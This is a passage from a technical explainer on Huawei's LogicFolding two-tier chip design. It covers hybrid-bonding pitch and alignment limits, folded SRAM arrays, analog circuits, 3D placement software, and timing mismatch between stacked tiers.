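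When pads are further apart than the wires, many signals have to run sideways to reach a pad and then sideways again on the other tier. At a 1.5-micrometre pitch, no point is more than 1.1 micrometres from a pad, but each detour takes up room in the top metal layers and gets in the way of other wires. Where many signals need to cross in the same place, the nearest pads fill up and some signals have to go much further. He Tingbo calls this the "bird-cage routing overhead" and writes that it effectively vanishes at a ratio of about 1.

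She wants the ratio to stay below roughly 3. With 720-nanometre wires, that allows a bonding pitch of up to 2.16 micrometres, which she gives as "below 2 μm". The limit of 3 is a practical guideline that she does not derive, so a design just above it won't necessarily fail. The Kirin 2026 meets the guideline, but its ratio is still about twice her ideal.

The 720-nanometre figure is hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis teardown of the Kirin 9030 Pro, where the wires in the top layer were 4,600 nanometres apart. At that pitch, the gear ratio would be 0.33, and Huawei would already be far past its goal. Chips often have one or two coarse layers at the top that mainly distribute power. He Tingbo probably means the highest layer used for ordinary signals, or the folded chip may have no coarse layers where the tiers meet.

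In the July revision, He Tingbo adds that the gear ratio changes how engineers can divide a chip. When the vertical connections are much coarser than the wiring, engineers assign whole functional blocks to one tier or the other by hand. As the ratio approaches 1, design software can choose a tier for much smaller pieces of a circuit. ZeR0 translates her description as a move from "discrete" to "continuous" optimisation. Each gate must still be on one tier or the other, so "continuous" loosely describes a very large number of small choices.

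### Fifty million connections

On a square grid, the number of bonds per unit of area is one divided by the square of the pitch. A pitch of 1.5 micrometres gives 1/2.25 = 0.444 bonds per square micrometre, or about 444,000 per square millimetre. If the Kirin 2026's die is 120.65 square millimetres, it has room for 53.6 million bonds.

Huawei's figure of about 50 million is 93% of that, so the pads would have to cover nearly the whole chip. The pitch and the total are consistent, but this doesn't confirm either, since Huawei may have calculated the total in the same way.

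Cailian's figure of 500,000 connections per square millimetre is slightly too high for a square grid, but it is more likely a rounded number than a sign of a staggered grid. A staggered grid, in which each row is offset by half a pitch, would hold about 513,000 connections per square millimetre, but it would have about 62 million bonds across the whole die.

The 10 to 15% of bonds that carry signals number between 5 and 7.5 million. Caixin's upper figure of 10 million would be 20%. If Huawei spread the 5 to 7.5 million evenly, they would be about 3.9 to 4.7 micrometres apart, and the gear ratio for signals alone would be between 5 and 7, well above He Tingbo's guideline. But Huawei folds only selected paths, so it can concentrate signal bonds where those paths cross between the tiers and use the bonds elsewhere for power.

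There are far more power bonds than the current requires. A chip that uses 5 watts at 0.9 volts draws about 5.6 amperes. If half of that current goes to the tier without TSVs through 43 million bonds, half of them for supply and half for return, each bond carries only about 0.13 microamperes, a tiny load for a copper pad of this size.

A more likely benefit is that every part of the second tier has a nearby power connection, which keeps the voltage steady when a block of circuits suddenly becomes active. Spacing the pads evenly also helps with manufacturing, because a surface polishes more evenly when the share of copper is the same everywhere. Manufacturers often add pads with no electrical function for this reason, so some of the 50 million would probably be there even if the chip didn't need them for power.

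### Towards 480 nanometres

Huawei plans to shrink the bonding pitch with each coming generation. TrendForce reports that test chips for the Kirin 2027 already have a 1-micrometre pitch and over 100 million connections, and that Huawei wants to reach 720 nanometres and over 200 million connections within three years. *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) gives 480 nanometres as the eventual target.

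The table below shows calculated values for each pitch on a die of the same size, assuming the top-metal pitch stays at 720 nanometres. The last column shows the misalignment equal to a third of the pitch.

| Bonding pitch | Stage | Gear ratio | Bonds per mm² | Bonds on 120.65 mm² | A third of the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 μm | Kirin 2026 | 2.1 | 444,000 | 54 million | 0.50 μm |
| 1 μm | Kirin 2027 test chips | 1.4 | 1 million | 121 million | 0.33 μm |
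| 720 nm | Planned within three years | 1.0 | 1.93 million | 233 million | 0.24 μm |
| 480 nm | Target | 0.67 | 4.34 million | 524 million | 0.16 μm |

The totals for 1 micrometre and 720 nanometres again fit Huawei's figures. At 720 nanometres, the gear ratio reaches He Tingbo's ideal of 1.

The 480-nanometre target goes beyond that, and CTB with Zhou Zhou say it would let the bonds connect directly to the finest metal layers. This can't mean the very finest layer if the process stays the same, because a 480-nanometre pitch is still almost fifteen times that of the lowest wires in the Kirin 9030 Pro. The bonds could match the pitch of some of the layers in between, so signals would pass through fewer layers before crossing to the other tier.

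The tolerable misalignment shrinks in proportion to the pitch. If each pad is half as wide as the pitch, the pads at a 1.5-micrometre pitch are 0.75 micrometres wide, and a misalignment of 0.5 micrometres leaves a third of each pad touching its partner. At a 1-micrometre pitch, the same error would make the pads miss each other. At 720 nanometres, some pads would touch the wrong neighbour and cause short circuits. Huawei's published limit of 0.5 micrometres is therefore only just enough for the first chip, and the test chips for the second must already be aligned more accurately.

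Even a small temperature difference between the wafers can use up this allowance. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree Celsius. If two wafers line up at the centre but one is a degree warmer, their patterns are misaligned by 0.39 micrometres at the edge, 150 millimetres away. That is more than a third of a 1-micrometre pitch. At a 480-nanometre pitch, a difference of 0.4 °C would be enough to use up the allowance.

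Wafers also warp, because the metal and insulator on top expand and shrink differently from the silicon underneath. Flattening a warped wafer stretches or shrinks its surface slightly. A 50-micrometre bow in a wafer of standard thickness changes the surface by about 1.7 parts per million, which moves the pattern at the edge by 0.26 micrometres. Bonding machines can compensate for part of a uniform stretch, but irregular warping shifts different parts of the wafer in different directions, so no single adjustment corrects all of them.

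Finer pads also need a flatter surface, because they are usually shallower and so expand less. A pad half a micrometre deep expands by only about 2.5 nanometres, half as much as a pad twice as deep, so the polishing machine has to control the height of the copper twice as precisely across the whole wafer. Dust also breaks more connections when the pads are finer. A particle one micrometre high can hold the stiff wafers apart over an area several millimetres wide, and each square millimetre of that gap contains 444,000 failed connections at a 1.5-micrometre pitch and more than four million at 480 nanometres.

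Bonding at a lower temperature leaves less stress between the layers when the stack cools and is gentler on tiers already in place, but the copper also expands less. If the oven heats the wafers by 180 °C instead of 300 °C, a pad one micrometre deep grows by 3 nanometres instead of 5, so the manufacturer has to polish more precisely. TrendForce reports that pitch, warpage, alignment and the design software need another three to five years of work.

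## What does stacking do for memory and analog circuits?

Caches are well suited to folding because they take up much of a phone chip and long, parallel wires cause much of their delay. The largest frequency gain in He Tingbo's May paper is for SRAM, the memory in those caches, which she says runs more than 40% faster. Her definition of LogicFolding also covers analog circuits, but the paper gives no results for them.

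### Inside an SRAM array

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, gates whose output is the opposite of their input. Each inverter feeds the other, so the pair keeps its state as long as it has power. The other two transistors are switches that connect the cell to the wires outside.

The cells form a grid. A word line runs along each row and controls the switches of every cell in it. Two bit lines run along each column, one for the stored bit and one for its opposite. Reading takes four steps.

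1. Control circuits charge both bit lines of each column to the same voltage.
2. A decoder translates the requested address into one row, and a driver raises the voltage of that row's word line.
3. The switches in the row turn on, and each cell starts to drain one of its two bit lines. The stored bit determines which one.
4. A sense amplifier at the end of the column detects which bit line has the lower voltage and outputs a full-strength 0 or 1.

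To write a bit, a strong driver at the end of the column pulls one bit line all the way down, which forces the cell into the new state.

Reading is slow because a tiny cell has to drain a long wire. The time it needs is about

t = C · ΔV / I

where C is the capacitance of the bit line, ΔV is the voltage difference that the sense amplifier can detect, and I is the cell's current. With 30 femtofarads, 50 millivolts and 20 microamperes, the result is 75 picoseconds. A bit line half as long has half the capacitance, so the cell needs only half the time, and recharging the line afterwards takes half the energy. Designers can't speed up a bit line with repeaters as they do other long wires, because its signal is too small and data has to travel both ways.

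A long word line is slow for the same reason as any other long wire. It also wastes energy, because when it turns on a row of 128 cells, each one starts to drain a bit line, even if the processor is reading only eight of the bits.

Designers therefore build large memories from many small arrays. Each array needs its own decoder and sense amplifiers, so shortening the lines takes up more chip area. Line length still matters in the newest processes. The VLSI Symposium (2026) highlighted a 2 nm SRAM from TSMC whose control circuits account for which row the processor is accessing. Its designers compared the power needed at the near and far ends of the bit line.

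### Two ways to fold an array

For example, an array with 512 rows and 128 columns holds 8 kilobytes. A designer can fold its bit lines by moving half of the rows to the other tier. Each tier then has 256 rows and 128 columns, so the bit lines are half as long and the word lines stay the same length. To fold the word lines instead, the designer moves half of the columns, which leaves 512 rows and 64 columns on each tier.

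If the decoder and sense amplifiers all stay on the lower tier, every line on the upper tier needs its own vertical connection. Folding the bit lines takes 256 connections for word lines and 2 × 128 for bit lines, or 512 in total. Folding the word lines takes 512 for word lines and 2 × 64 for bit lines, or 640 in total. For an array with R rows and C columns, folding the bit lines takes R/2 + 2C connections and folding the word lines takes R + C, so which option needs fewer connections depends on the array's shape.

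*Multi-Tier 3D SRAM Module Design* (2024), by Iyer, Kim and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, compares both kinds of folding with a flat array. The team drew complete layouts for a freely available 15 nm process, extracted the resistance and capacitance of the wires, and simulated the circuits at 0.8 volts, but did not manufacture a chip. These are their results for the 8-kilobyte array.

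| | Flat | Bit lines folded | Word lines folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read time (picoseconds) | 179 | 146 | 146 |
| Write time (picoseconds) | 75 | 40 | 67 |
| Energy per read (femtojoules) | 278 | 255 | 236 |
| Energy per write (femtojoules) | 304 | 253 | 229 |
| Footprint (square micrometres) | 11,118 | 7,752 | 4,664 |

Halving the bit lines nearly halved the write time but cut the read time by only 19%. A write has to pull a bit line all the way down, so the line accounts for most of the delay. During a read, the sense amplifier in this design needs a difference of only 50 millivolts, and much of the time goes to circuits that folding doesn't change.

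Folding the word lines saved more energy than folding the bit lines, probably because only one tier's half of the row turns on, so only half as many bit lines drain. It also reduced the footprint by 58%, more than the 50% that stacking alone would give. With half as many columns on each tier, the array needs only half as many of the circuits at the ends of the columns. Folding the bit lines left those circuits the same size and reduced the footprint by only 30%.

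The upper tier holds only memory cells, so it is smaller than the lower tier, by about 57% with folded bit lines and 30% with folded word lines. Unless the designer can fit other circuits into the leftover area, that silicon is wasted and some of the footprint saving is lost.

The gains were broadly similar in a 2-kilobyte array, where folding the bit lines cut the read time by 16% and the write time by 61%. The percentages would probably be smaller in a real product, because folding the array wouldn't shrink its control circuits. Iyer and colleagues compared their flat array with a commercial 16 nm memory of the larger size, which used 628 femtojoules per read, more than twice as much. They attribute part of the gap to the commercial memory's more elaborate control circuits.

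The team also put six of the larger arrays into the layout of a small open-source processor. The highest clock frequency rose from 1,007 MHz to 1,111 MHz with folded bit lines and 1,360 MHz with folded word lines. Faster memory can't explain most of the second gain, because the clock period fell by 258 picoseconds while the arrays saved only about 34 picoseconds per read. The rest presumably came from shorter wires around the smaller memory blocks, or from the design software producing a better layout. Total power fell by less than 3% in both cases.

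### Are Huawei's connections fine enough?

The Georgia Tech design relies on much finer vertical connections than Huawei has. Its word lines are 128 nanometres apart, and each one on the upper tier connects to the decoder below through a via at the same spacing. Only sequential 3D integration, which builds the upper transistors directly on top of the lower ones, can currently make vias this close together. Iyer and colleagues rejected hybrid bonding as too coarse. They assumed each via has a resistance of 100 ohms and a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, which adds at most 1 picosecond of delay.

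At Huawei's pitch of 1.5 micrometres, the edge of the array has room for only one pad for every twelve word lines. The pads would have to be arranged in twelve rows, and some word lines would need about 18 micrometres of extra wire to reach their pads. Folding shortens each word line by about 49 micrometres, so the extra wire could use up more than a third of the saving. The problem would be worse in a 7 nm-class process, where the cells are smaller and the lines closer together.

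Huawei has enough connections in total. The 640 pads for one array would take up 1,440 square micrometres, less than a third of the array's folded footprint. Five million signal bonds, the lower estimate for the Kirin 2026, could connect about 7,800 arrays, or 62 megabytes of memory.

An even finer division would split the SRAM cell itself. In Illinois Grainger Engineering's *A new way to build chips*, the materials scientist Qing Cao proposes distributing the cell's six transistors across several layers. Huawei couldn't do this with its current bonds, because a single pad on a 1.5-micrometre grid takes up 2.25 square micrometres, enough room for about 23 of Georgia Tech's cells.

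### What is behind Huawei's 40%?

He Tingbo writes that the speed, energy and area of SRAM "depend strongly on bit-line and word-line length". She reports that LogicFolding shortened the critical paths, reduced the energy per bit and raised the frequency by over 40%. She does not give the size of the memory, the test voltage, the baseline design or a figure for the energy reduction. TechSoda's and TrendForce's accounts of the July revision don't include these details either.

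Georgia Tech's fastest folded array reduced the read time by 19%, which would allow a frequency about 23% higher (1/0.81 = 1.23). Huawei reports a 40% higher frequency, nearly twice the gain, with connections about twelve times further apart. Folding the lines of a small array is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Huawei's memory may have been much larger than Georgia Tech's arrays. According to Silicon Semiconductor, Huawei said in the May keynote that wires and communication cause over 70% of the delay in a 1-megabit SRAM. An SRAM of that size holds 128 kilobytes, as much as sixteen of Georgia Tech's larger arrays, so much of its wiring probably runs between arrays instead of inside them.

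Suppose wires cause exactly 70% of the delay and folding shortens them all by 29%, the ideal case for a square block. If wire delay is proportional to length, the access takes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.80 of the old time, and the frequency rises by about 26%. If wire delay is proportional to the square of the length, the access takes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65 of the old time, and the frequency rises by 54%. Huawei's figure lies between the two, so it is plausible for a large memory. But the 70% also comes from Huawei, and nobody outside the company has published a measurement of the SRAM.

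Speeding up the whole cache access by 40% would cut the processor's wait from twelve clock cycles to ten, but it wouldn't make the processor itself 40% faster. An access that takes 12 cycles at 2.75 GHz lasts 4.36 nanoseconds. With the speedup, it would last 3.12 nanoseconds, or 9.7 cycles at the new clock speed of 3.1 GHz, which rounds up to ten because the processor waits for whole cycles. Designers could also keep the old access time and use the gain for a larger cache or a lower voltage.

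### Moving a whole cache

A designer can also leave the arrays flat and put the entire cache on the other tier, as AMD does with the extra cache in some of its processors. The word lines and bit lines stay as long as before, but the cache can sit directly above or below the circuits that use it.

At the density of Georgia Tech's flat arrays, a 1-megabyte cache would measure about 1.2 millimetres on each side. On a flat chip, the unit that requests data sits beside the cache. From the middle of one edge, its signal to a far corner travels 1.2 millimetres across and 0.6 millimetres up or down. If the unit is stacked above the cache's centre, the signal travels only 0.6 millimetres in each direction. At 0.2 picoseconds per micrometre, the delay of the wire with repeaters in the earlier example, this saves 120 picoseconds each way, or 240 picoseconds per round trip, which is about two thirds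 of a clock cycle at 2.75 GHz.

This arrangement needs far fewer vertical connections. Folding the word lines of all 128 arrays in the cache would take about 82,000, while a cache that stays whole needs connections only for addresses, data and control signals. If it has separate wires for sending and receiving 64 bytes at a time, it needs 1,024 data connections and perhaps a hundred others, and Huawei's bonding pitch is easily fine enough for that many.

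Evidence from the finished chip points mostly to this second approach. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a report on die photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro, describes one tier for logic and another for SRAM and caches. Bùi writes in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (2026) that the CPU core's caches are directly beneath the units that load and store its data.

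Huawei's explanation is consistent with both approaches. He Tingbo's paper emphasises the lines inside an array, while Silicon Semiconductor's report on her keynote also mentions shorter distances between the arrays and the processor cores. If the 40% includes the path to the core, much of it could come from moving whole caches.

Bùi also reports that Huawei used an older process for the cache tier than for the logic, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. A comparison with the previous chip's SRAM may therefore reflect differences in process as well as layout.

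### Is there any evidence for analog circuits?

The abstract of He Tingbo's July revision still lists analog circuits among those that LogicFolding divides between tiers, but neither the May paper nor any published account of the July version reports an analog measurement. TechSoda and TrendForce repeat the definition but give figures only for density, voltage, area, frequency and power. The September paper on heat covers the CPU, GPU and NPU, which are all digital. The May paper describes an analog driver and amplifier, but they belong to an optical link for AI systems and are unrelated to folding.

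It still makes sense to put analog circuits on a separate tier, because they gain much less from a finer process than digital circuits do. A digital gate only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1, so it can tolerate small errors. Many analog circuits depend on pairs of transistors that behave almost identically, which is harder to achieve with smaller transistors. The typical random difference between two transistors is inversely proportional to the square root of their area, so transistors with a quarter of the area differ twice as much.

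Capacitors limit the size of analog circuits too. Heat makes the charge on a capacitor fluctuate, and the resulting noise voltage is

√(k · T / C)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and C is the capacitance. At room temperature, a capacitor of 1 picofarad has a noise of about 64 microvolts. Halving the noise takes four times the capacitance, whichever process the manufacturer uses. Circuits that send signals off the chip also have to handle higher voltages, for which the smallest transistors are too fragile.

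Analog circuits take up a growing share of the chip as everything else shrinks. If they occupy 10 square millimetres of a 100-square-millimetre chip and a finer process halves the area of the rest, their share rises from 10% to 18%. Moving them to a tier made on an older process frees space for logic on the finer tier.

Bùi's account suggests that Huawei has done this to some extent. In it, the input/output circuits and the phase-locked loops (PLLs) are on the same older-process tier as the caches. A PLL generates the chip's clock signal, usually with analog circuits that keep an oscillator in step with a slower reference. This is the only evidence from the product about analog circuits, and it covers only their location. It doesn't show that the move improved their performance, or that any single analog circuit spans both tiers, since Huawei could have moved each PLL whole.

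### Noise, power and mismatch

Stacking changes how digital circuits disturb analog ones. On a flat chip, noise from switching gates travels through the silicon that all the circuits share. Two tiers have separate silicon, which weakens that path. But Huawei bonds the tiers with their wiring face to face, so a digital wire can lie directly opposite an analog one and disturb it.

If two such wires, each 1 micrometre wide and 100 micrometres long, face each other across 2 micrometres of silicon oxide, the capacitance between them is about 1.7 femtofarads. When the digital wire switches by 0.9 volts, an analog wire with a total capacitance of 100 femtofarads jumps by about 15 millivolts, compared with thermal noise of only about 0.2 millivolts. Designers can put a grounded sheet of metal between the wires, but it takes up part of a metal layer and blocks most connections through that area.

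A noisy power supply is another risk. When a large block of logic starts working, it draws more current and the supply voltage dips. The frequency of a simple oscillator changes roughly in proportion to its supply voltage, so a 9-millivolt dip on a 0.9-volt supply would change a 364-picosecond clock period by almost 4 picoseconds if nothing corrected it. That would come out of the 24-picosecond clock allowance in the earlier example. A PLL usually has its own filtered supply for this reason, but in a stack that supply may have to cross a tier full of switching logic. If Bùi's description is right, Huawei avoids some of this problem because the PLLs are on the lower tier, closest to the package.

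The differences between wafers that complicate clock timing also affect analog circuits. Designers would have to keep each matched pair of transistors on one tier, which rules out the finest kind of folding for many analog circuits.

Folded memory has the same problem. If the cells on one tier deliver 10% less current, their bit lines take 11% longer to reach the voltage difference that the sense amplifier needs. Designers must either time every read for the slower tier or give each tier its own timing.

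Makers of stacked memory already correct for such differences. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's HBM4, a stack of memory chips for AI processors, uses adaptive body bias to compensate for variation between its layers. Body bias is a voltage applied to the silicon beneath the transistors to make them switch on more or less easily. It has much less effect on the fin-shaped transistors of 7 nm-class processes, because the gate wraps around the fin and largely shields it from the silicon below. So Huawei would more likely adjust the timing or supply voltage of each tier.

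### The precedent of image sensors

Analog and digital tiers already work together in mass-produced camera sensors. Each pixel has a photodiode, which turns light into electric charge, and a few transistors that turn the charge into a voltage. Converters then translate the voltages into numbers for digital circuits to process.

Sony began selling stacked image sensors in 2012, with the pixels on one tier and the processing circuits on the other. In 2016 it introduced sensors that join the tiers with directly bonded copper pads, the type of connection Huawei now uses. Stacking let Sony make the pixel wafer with a process suited to capturing light and the other wafer with an ordinary logic process. Moving the processing circuits from beside the pixels to underneath them also made the sensor smaller.

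In 2018, Sony presented an experimental sensor with a separate converter under each of its 1.46 million pixels. About three million copper connections join the pixels to the converters. The sensor showed that very large numbers of small analog signals can cross a bonded surface.

Image sensors can cancel many of the errors that stacking introduces. A typical sensor measures each pixel twice, once just after clearing it and once with the charge from the light, and subtracts the first value from the second. This removes any constant offset, including one caused by differences between the wafers. The sensor also has plenty of time to read each row. If it reads 3,000 rows 30 times per second, it has 11 microseconds per row, or about 30,000 clock cycles of a phone's CPU. A PLL or a fast off-chip link in a processor has less than a nanosecond for each cycle and sits next to logic that draws several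 watts. The success of stacked sensors is therefore weak evidence of how well Huawei could fold those circuits.

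## How is one circuit divided between two tiers?

A processor core contains millions of gates, and each one has to go on one of the two tiers. Chip designers leave most such decisions to software, but the standard software arranges gates on a single plane. The table shows the main steps of the normal design flow and what a second tier changes.

| Step | On a flat chip | With two tiers |
|---|---|---|
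| Synthesis | Software translates the designers' code into a network of gates | It can choose gates well only if it can predict which wires will become short |
| Placement | Software gives each gate a position | Each gate also needs a tier, and each signal that crosses needs a bonding pad |
| Clock tree | Software adds buffers and wires that carry the clock to every flip-flop | The clock has to arrive at the same time on two pieces of silicon |
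| Routing | Software draws the wires in the metal layers | Wires can use both tiers' metal layers and compete for the pads between them |
| Timing check | Software checks that every signal arrives in time, even on unusually slow or fast silicon | One tier can be slow while the other is fast |

Designers repeat these steps many times because early estimates are often wrong. During synthesis the gates have no positions yet, so the software can only guess how long the wires will be. *BottleneckNet* (何, 邸 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the slowest paths predicted at this stage often differ considerably from the slowest ones in the finished layout. Three of the paper's six authors work at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip division. Folding makes the guess harder because a wire's length also depends on which tiers its gates are on, and designers haven't decided that yet.

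### Whole blocks or single cells

The simplest approach is to divide a chip by block. Engineers put each large unit, such as a cache or a graphics core, entirely on one tier, then design each tier separately with ordinary tools. Twenty blocks can be split between two tiers in about a million ways, but most of these make no sense, so an experienced team can find a good one by hand.

Dividing by cell means choosing a tier for each standard cell, a ready-made layout of one gate or flip-flop. Unlike moving whole blocks, this can shorten the wires inside a block, but it needs many more vertical connections. Park, Ku and colleagues (2021) report that chips made by sequential 3D integration outperform stacks connected by TSVs, mainly because their vertical connections are orders of magnitude denser.

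Engineers estimate how many wires leave a group of gates with Rent's rule, a pattern found in real circuits:

T = t · gᵖ

Here g is the number of gates, t is the number of connections on a single gate, and p is usually between 0.5 and 0.75. With t = 3 and p = 0.6, about 11,940 wires leave a block of one million gates, and about 7,880 leave each half of it. The two halves must therefore share about 1,900 wires ((2 × 7,880 − 11,940) / 2), and each of these needs a pad if the halves go on different tiers.

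Assuming four transistors per gate and Huawei's stated density, the folded block covers about 0.017 square millimetres. He Tingbo says the connections in some of the most advanced commercial logic chips are about 10 micrometres apart. At that spacing, only about 170 would fit over this block. At Huawei's spacing of 1.5 micrometres, about 7,500 fit, which makes it possible to split the block in half.

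Software still cannot assign parts of a circuit to either tier with complete freedom. If it divided the same block into clusters of 100 gates and picked a tier for each at random, about 116,000 wires would cross between tiers, but even a 480-nanometre pitch provides only about 73,000 pads. Good software would need far fewer crossings because it would keep closely connected clusters on the same tier, but a finer pitch would give it more freedom.

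In her September paper, He Tingbo writes that Huawei's engineers looked for the longest, slowest and most power-hungry routes in the NPU, CPU, GPU and digital signal processor (DSP), and redesigned each block to occupy both tiers. A block could occupy both tiers with its logic on one and its cache on the other, which would fit Downing's report, so the engineers did not necessarily divide the logic cell by cell.

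### Adapting flat tools

Academic researchers have spent years getting software designed for single-tier chips to produce two-tier layouts. One of the best-known methods is Compact-2D, which Sung Kyu Lim's group at Georgia Tech presented in 2018.

1. The designer gives the flat tool an area twice as large as the final footprint, enough for all the cells side by side.
2. The tool places the cells, but with each wire's resistance and capacitance per micrometre set to 0.707 of the real value. This imitates the shorter wires of the folded chip.
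3. A program multiplies all positions by 0.707, so that the layout fits the final footprint. The cells now overlap.
4. The program divides the footprint into small squares and splits the cells in each one between the tiers. It balances the area on both sides and cuts as few wires as possible.
5. The tool moves the cells slightly to remove the remaining overlaps, and then routes the wires.

The method benefits from decades of work on tools for flat circuits, and its cells are small enough to divide the circuit finely. However, it fixes most of the horizontal positions before it chooses any tiers. Cutting as few wires as possible also makes most sense when vertical connections are scarce. If there are plenty of pads, a few more connections between tiers might make the circuit faster.

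Macro-3D, a 2020 method from Bamberg, Lim and colleagues, suits a chip with large memories on one tier. It gives the flat tool a single description of both tiers' metal layers and treats the memories as if they took up almost no silicon. The tool can then place the logic across the whole footprint and route wires to the memories above or below. This avoids choosing a tier for each gate, but it leaves all the logic on one tier.

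Putting gates on the wrong tiers can make wires longer than they would be on a flat chip. Suppose one wire joins four gates in a row, at 0, 50, 100 and 150 micrometres. On a flat chip it is 150 micrometres long. If the first and third gates go on the lower tier and the second and fourth on the upper, each tier needs its own 100-micrometre wire, for a total of 200, plus a pad to join them. Putting the first two gates on one tier and the last two on the other keeps the total at 150.

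### Optimising both tiers at once

The other family of methods places cells in the whole volume from the start, so the software can change a cell's tier and horizontal position together. *Analytical Die-to-Die 3D Placement with Bistratal Wirelength Model and GPU Acceleration* (Liao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) estimates the wire length on each tier separately, which counts the extra length in the four-gate example. Many of these methods treat cells as electric charges that repel one another. The repulsion spreads out crowded cells while wires pull connected ones together, until the cells settle onto two tiers.

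Choosing a tier is an either-or decision, which is awkward for methods that improve a layout in many small steps. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Partitioning With Dual-Max 3D Wirelength Model and Hybrid Bonding Terminal Awareness*, therefore replace it with a probability. If two connected gates have probabilities a and b of being on the upper tier, for example, the chance that their wire crosses is

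a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, this is 26%. A small change in either probability changes the result slightly, so the software can calculate which way to move each probability to improve the layout and adjust all the gates at once. At the end, it assigns each gate to one tier.

Peking University presented a prototype of this second kind, designed for LogicFolding, in May 2026, within days of Huawei's keynote. According to 钛媒体's *韬（τ）定律对EDA提出哪些新要求?*, the university criticises existing "pseudo-3D" flows for fixing each module to one die after synthesis. Its own tool lets standard cells move freely between dies and can restructure logic across them. TrendForce's *Peking Univ. Unveils EDA for Huawei LogicFolding* (2026) adds that the tool has to optimise vertical heat paths together with the wiring.

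The 30% saving in total wire length mentioned earlier comes from this prototype, and the researchers also reported better performance and heat management. Published accounts don't specify whether the conventional layouts in the comparison were flat or already had two tiers. If they were flat, stacking alone would ideally save 29%, so the tool would be achieving about the saving that geometry allows. If they were two-tier layouts made with an adapted flat tool, the whole 30% would come from the new method.

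*Open3DBench* (2025), an open-source system for comparing 3D design methods, also found that layouts with shorter wires don't always have better performance, power or area. It reduced wire length by 24% and improved timing by 31% compared with flat flows, but improved power by only 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* stresses that a university prototype is far from commercial software, which chipmakers trust only after connecting it to a foundry's process data and testing it on thousands of designs.

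Research has since moved towards complete flows. *CU-3D* (2026) covers the path from a designer's code to a finished 3D layout, and *ReSynP3D* (2026) both changes gates and moves them between tiers during placement. The software can therefore choose a different gate once it has worked out where the wires will run, instead of relying on estimates made during synthesis.

### Who can supply the software?

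Synopsys and Cadence, the two largest American suppliers, sell 3D design platforms, but Tom's Hardware describes these as tools for combining separate dies in a package, not for folding a single chip's logic. It also said in May that no Chinese company had a complete digital design flow that could compete with the American ones on advanced processes.

Chinese suppliers have responded quickly. Cao reports in *China’s chip design software firms back Huawei’s new scaling law* that Empyrean released Argus, which checks finished 3D layouts, and described 3D chips as a key way to put Huawei's scaling law into practice. In September, 合见工软 (UniVista) announced a more ambitious product, UniVista 3DIC Designer. 凤凰网's *国产EDA再突破！国内首款三维芯片物理设计工具发布* (2026) reports the company's claims that the tool supports folding across two or three dies, places individual cells in 3D and can handle designs with a billion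 gates, but gives no test results.

Huawei launched its first folded phone chip only days later, so its engineers must have designed the chip with other tools. In May, He Tingbo mentioned "preliminary internal tools" that produce useful results and promised details in the coming months, but her September paper doesn't describe them. In *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law*, an analysis for TechInsights, Hutcheson (2026) calls the progress of China's design software companies the biggest unknown in Huawei's plan.

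### When the tiers run at different speeds

Even with a perfect layout, the two tiers don't match. Factories process wafers in batches called lots, usually of 25, and small differences in temperature, etching or layer thickness make the circuits on some wafers faster than on others. The two tiers may come from different lots, and He Tingbo writes that they sometimes come from different process nodes. She writes that wafers differ in the voltage at which transistors switch on, the current they deliver, and the resistance and capacitance of the wires.

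The earlier critical path, now folded, runs at 3.1 GHz, so each clock cycle lasts 323 picoseconds. The first flip-flop and half the gates are on the lower tier, and the rest are on the upper. On each tier, the clock signal takes 400 picoseconds to pass through its buffers to the flip-flops. Suppose the lower tier turns out 5% slower than planned and the upper tier 5% faster.

| Times in picoseconds | Tiers match | Lower 5% slower, upper 5% faster |
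|---|---|---|
| First flip-flop (lower tier) | 40 | 42 |
| Gates on the lower tier | 100 | 105 |
| Wire and crossing | 39 | 39 |
| Gates on the upper tier | 100 | 95 |
| Second flip-flop (upper tier) | 20 | 19 |
| Time needed | 299 | 300 |
| Time available | 323 | 283 |
| Left over | 24 | −17 |

The signal takes almost the same time as before, because the slow half and the fast half nearly cancel out. But the clock reaches the first flip-flop after 420 picoseconds and the second after 380, so the second reads its input 40 picoseconds too early. The path would need a cycle of at least 340 picoseconds, which limits the clock to 2.94 GHz, and running at that limit would leave no safety allowance.

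A signal going the other way can arrive too soon. Suppose a flip-flop on the fast upper tier connects directly to one on the lower tier. The upper flip-flop receives its clock tick at 380 picoseconds and takes 38 more to put out a new bit. The bit takes 4 picoseconds to cross, so it arrives at 422. The lower flip-flop receives the same tick at 420, and its input must hold the old bit for 10 picoseconds after that, until 430. The new bit replaces the old one 8 picoseconds too soon, causing a hold fault.

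Designers can add delay gates to such short paths, though these take up area and use power. They can also let both tiers share most of the clock tree. If the clock signal spends its first 320 picoseconds in shared buffers on one tier, only the last 80 picoseconds differ between tiers, and the mismatch falls from 40 to 8 picoseconds.

The timing check also gets longer. If engineers test slow, typical and fast silicon, a flat chip has three cases, two tiers have nine and three tiers have 27.

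Lower voltages make the mismatch worse. A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the voltage at which it switches on. Under a common approximation, with a switch-on voltage of about 0.3 volts, a 0.03-volt difference in switch-on voltage between the tiers changes their relative speed by about 7% at a supply of 0.9 volts and about 17% at 0.55 volts. Huawei runs the folded NPU at 0.55 volts when it only has to match its predecessor. The slower clock in that mode gives late signals plenty of time to arrive, but it doesn't prevent hold faults.

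### Adjusting the clock after manufacture

The exact speed of each tier isn't known until the wafers are finished, so Huawei corrects part of the problem afterwards by adjusting the clock skew. He Tingbo credits this adjustment with over 5% of the SoC's performance. In a typical scheme, the clock buffers have several selectable delays, and a test machine measures each chip, chooses the settings and stores them permanently.

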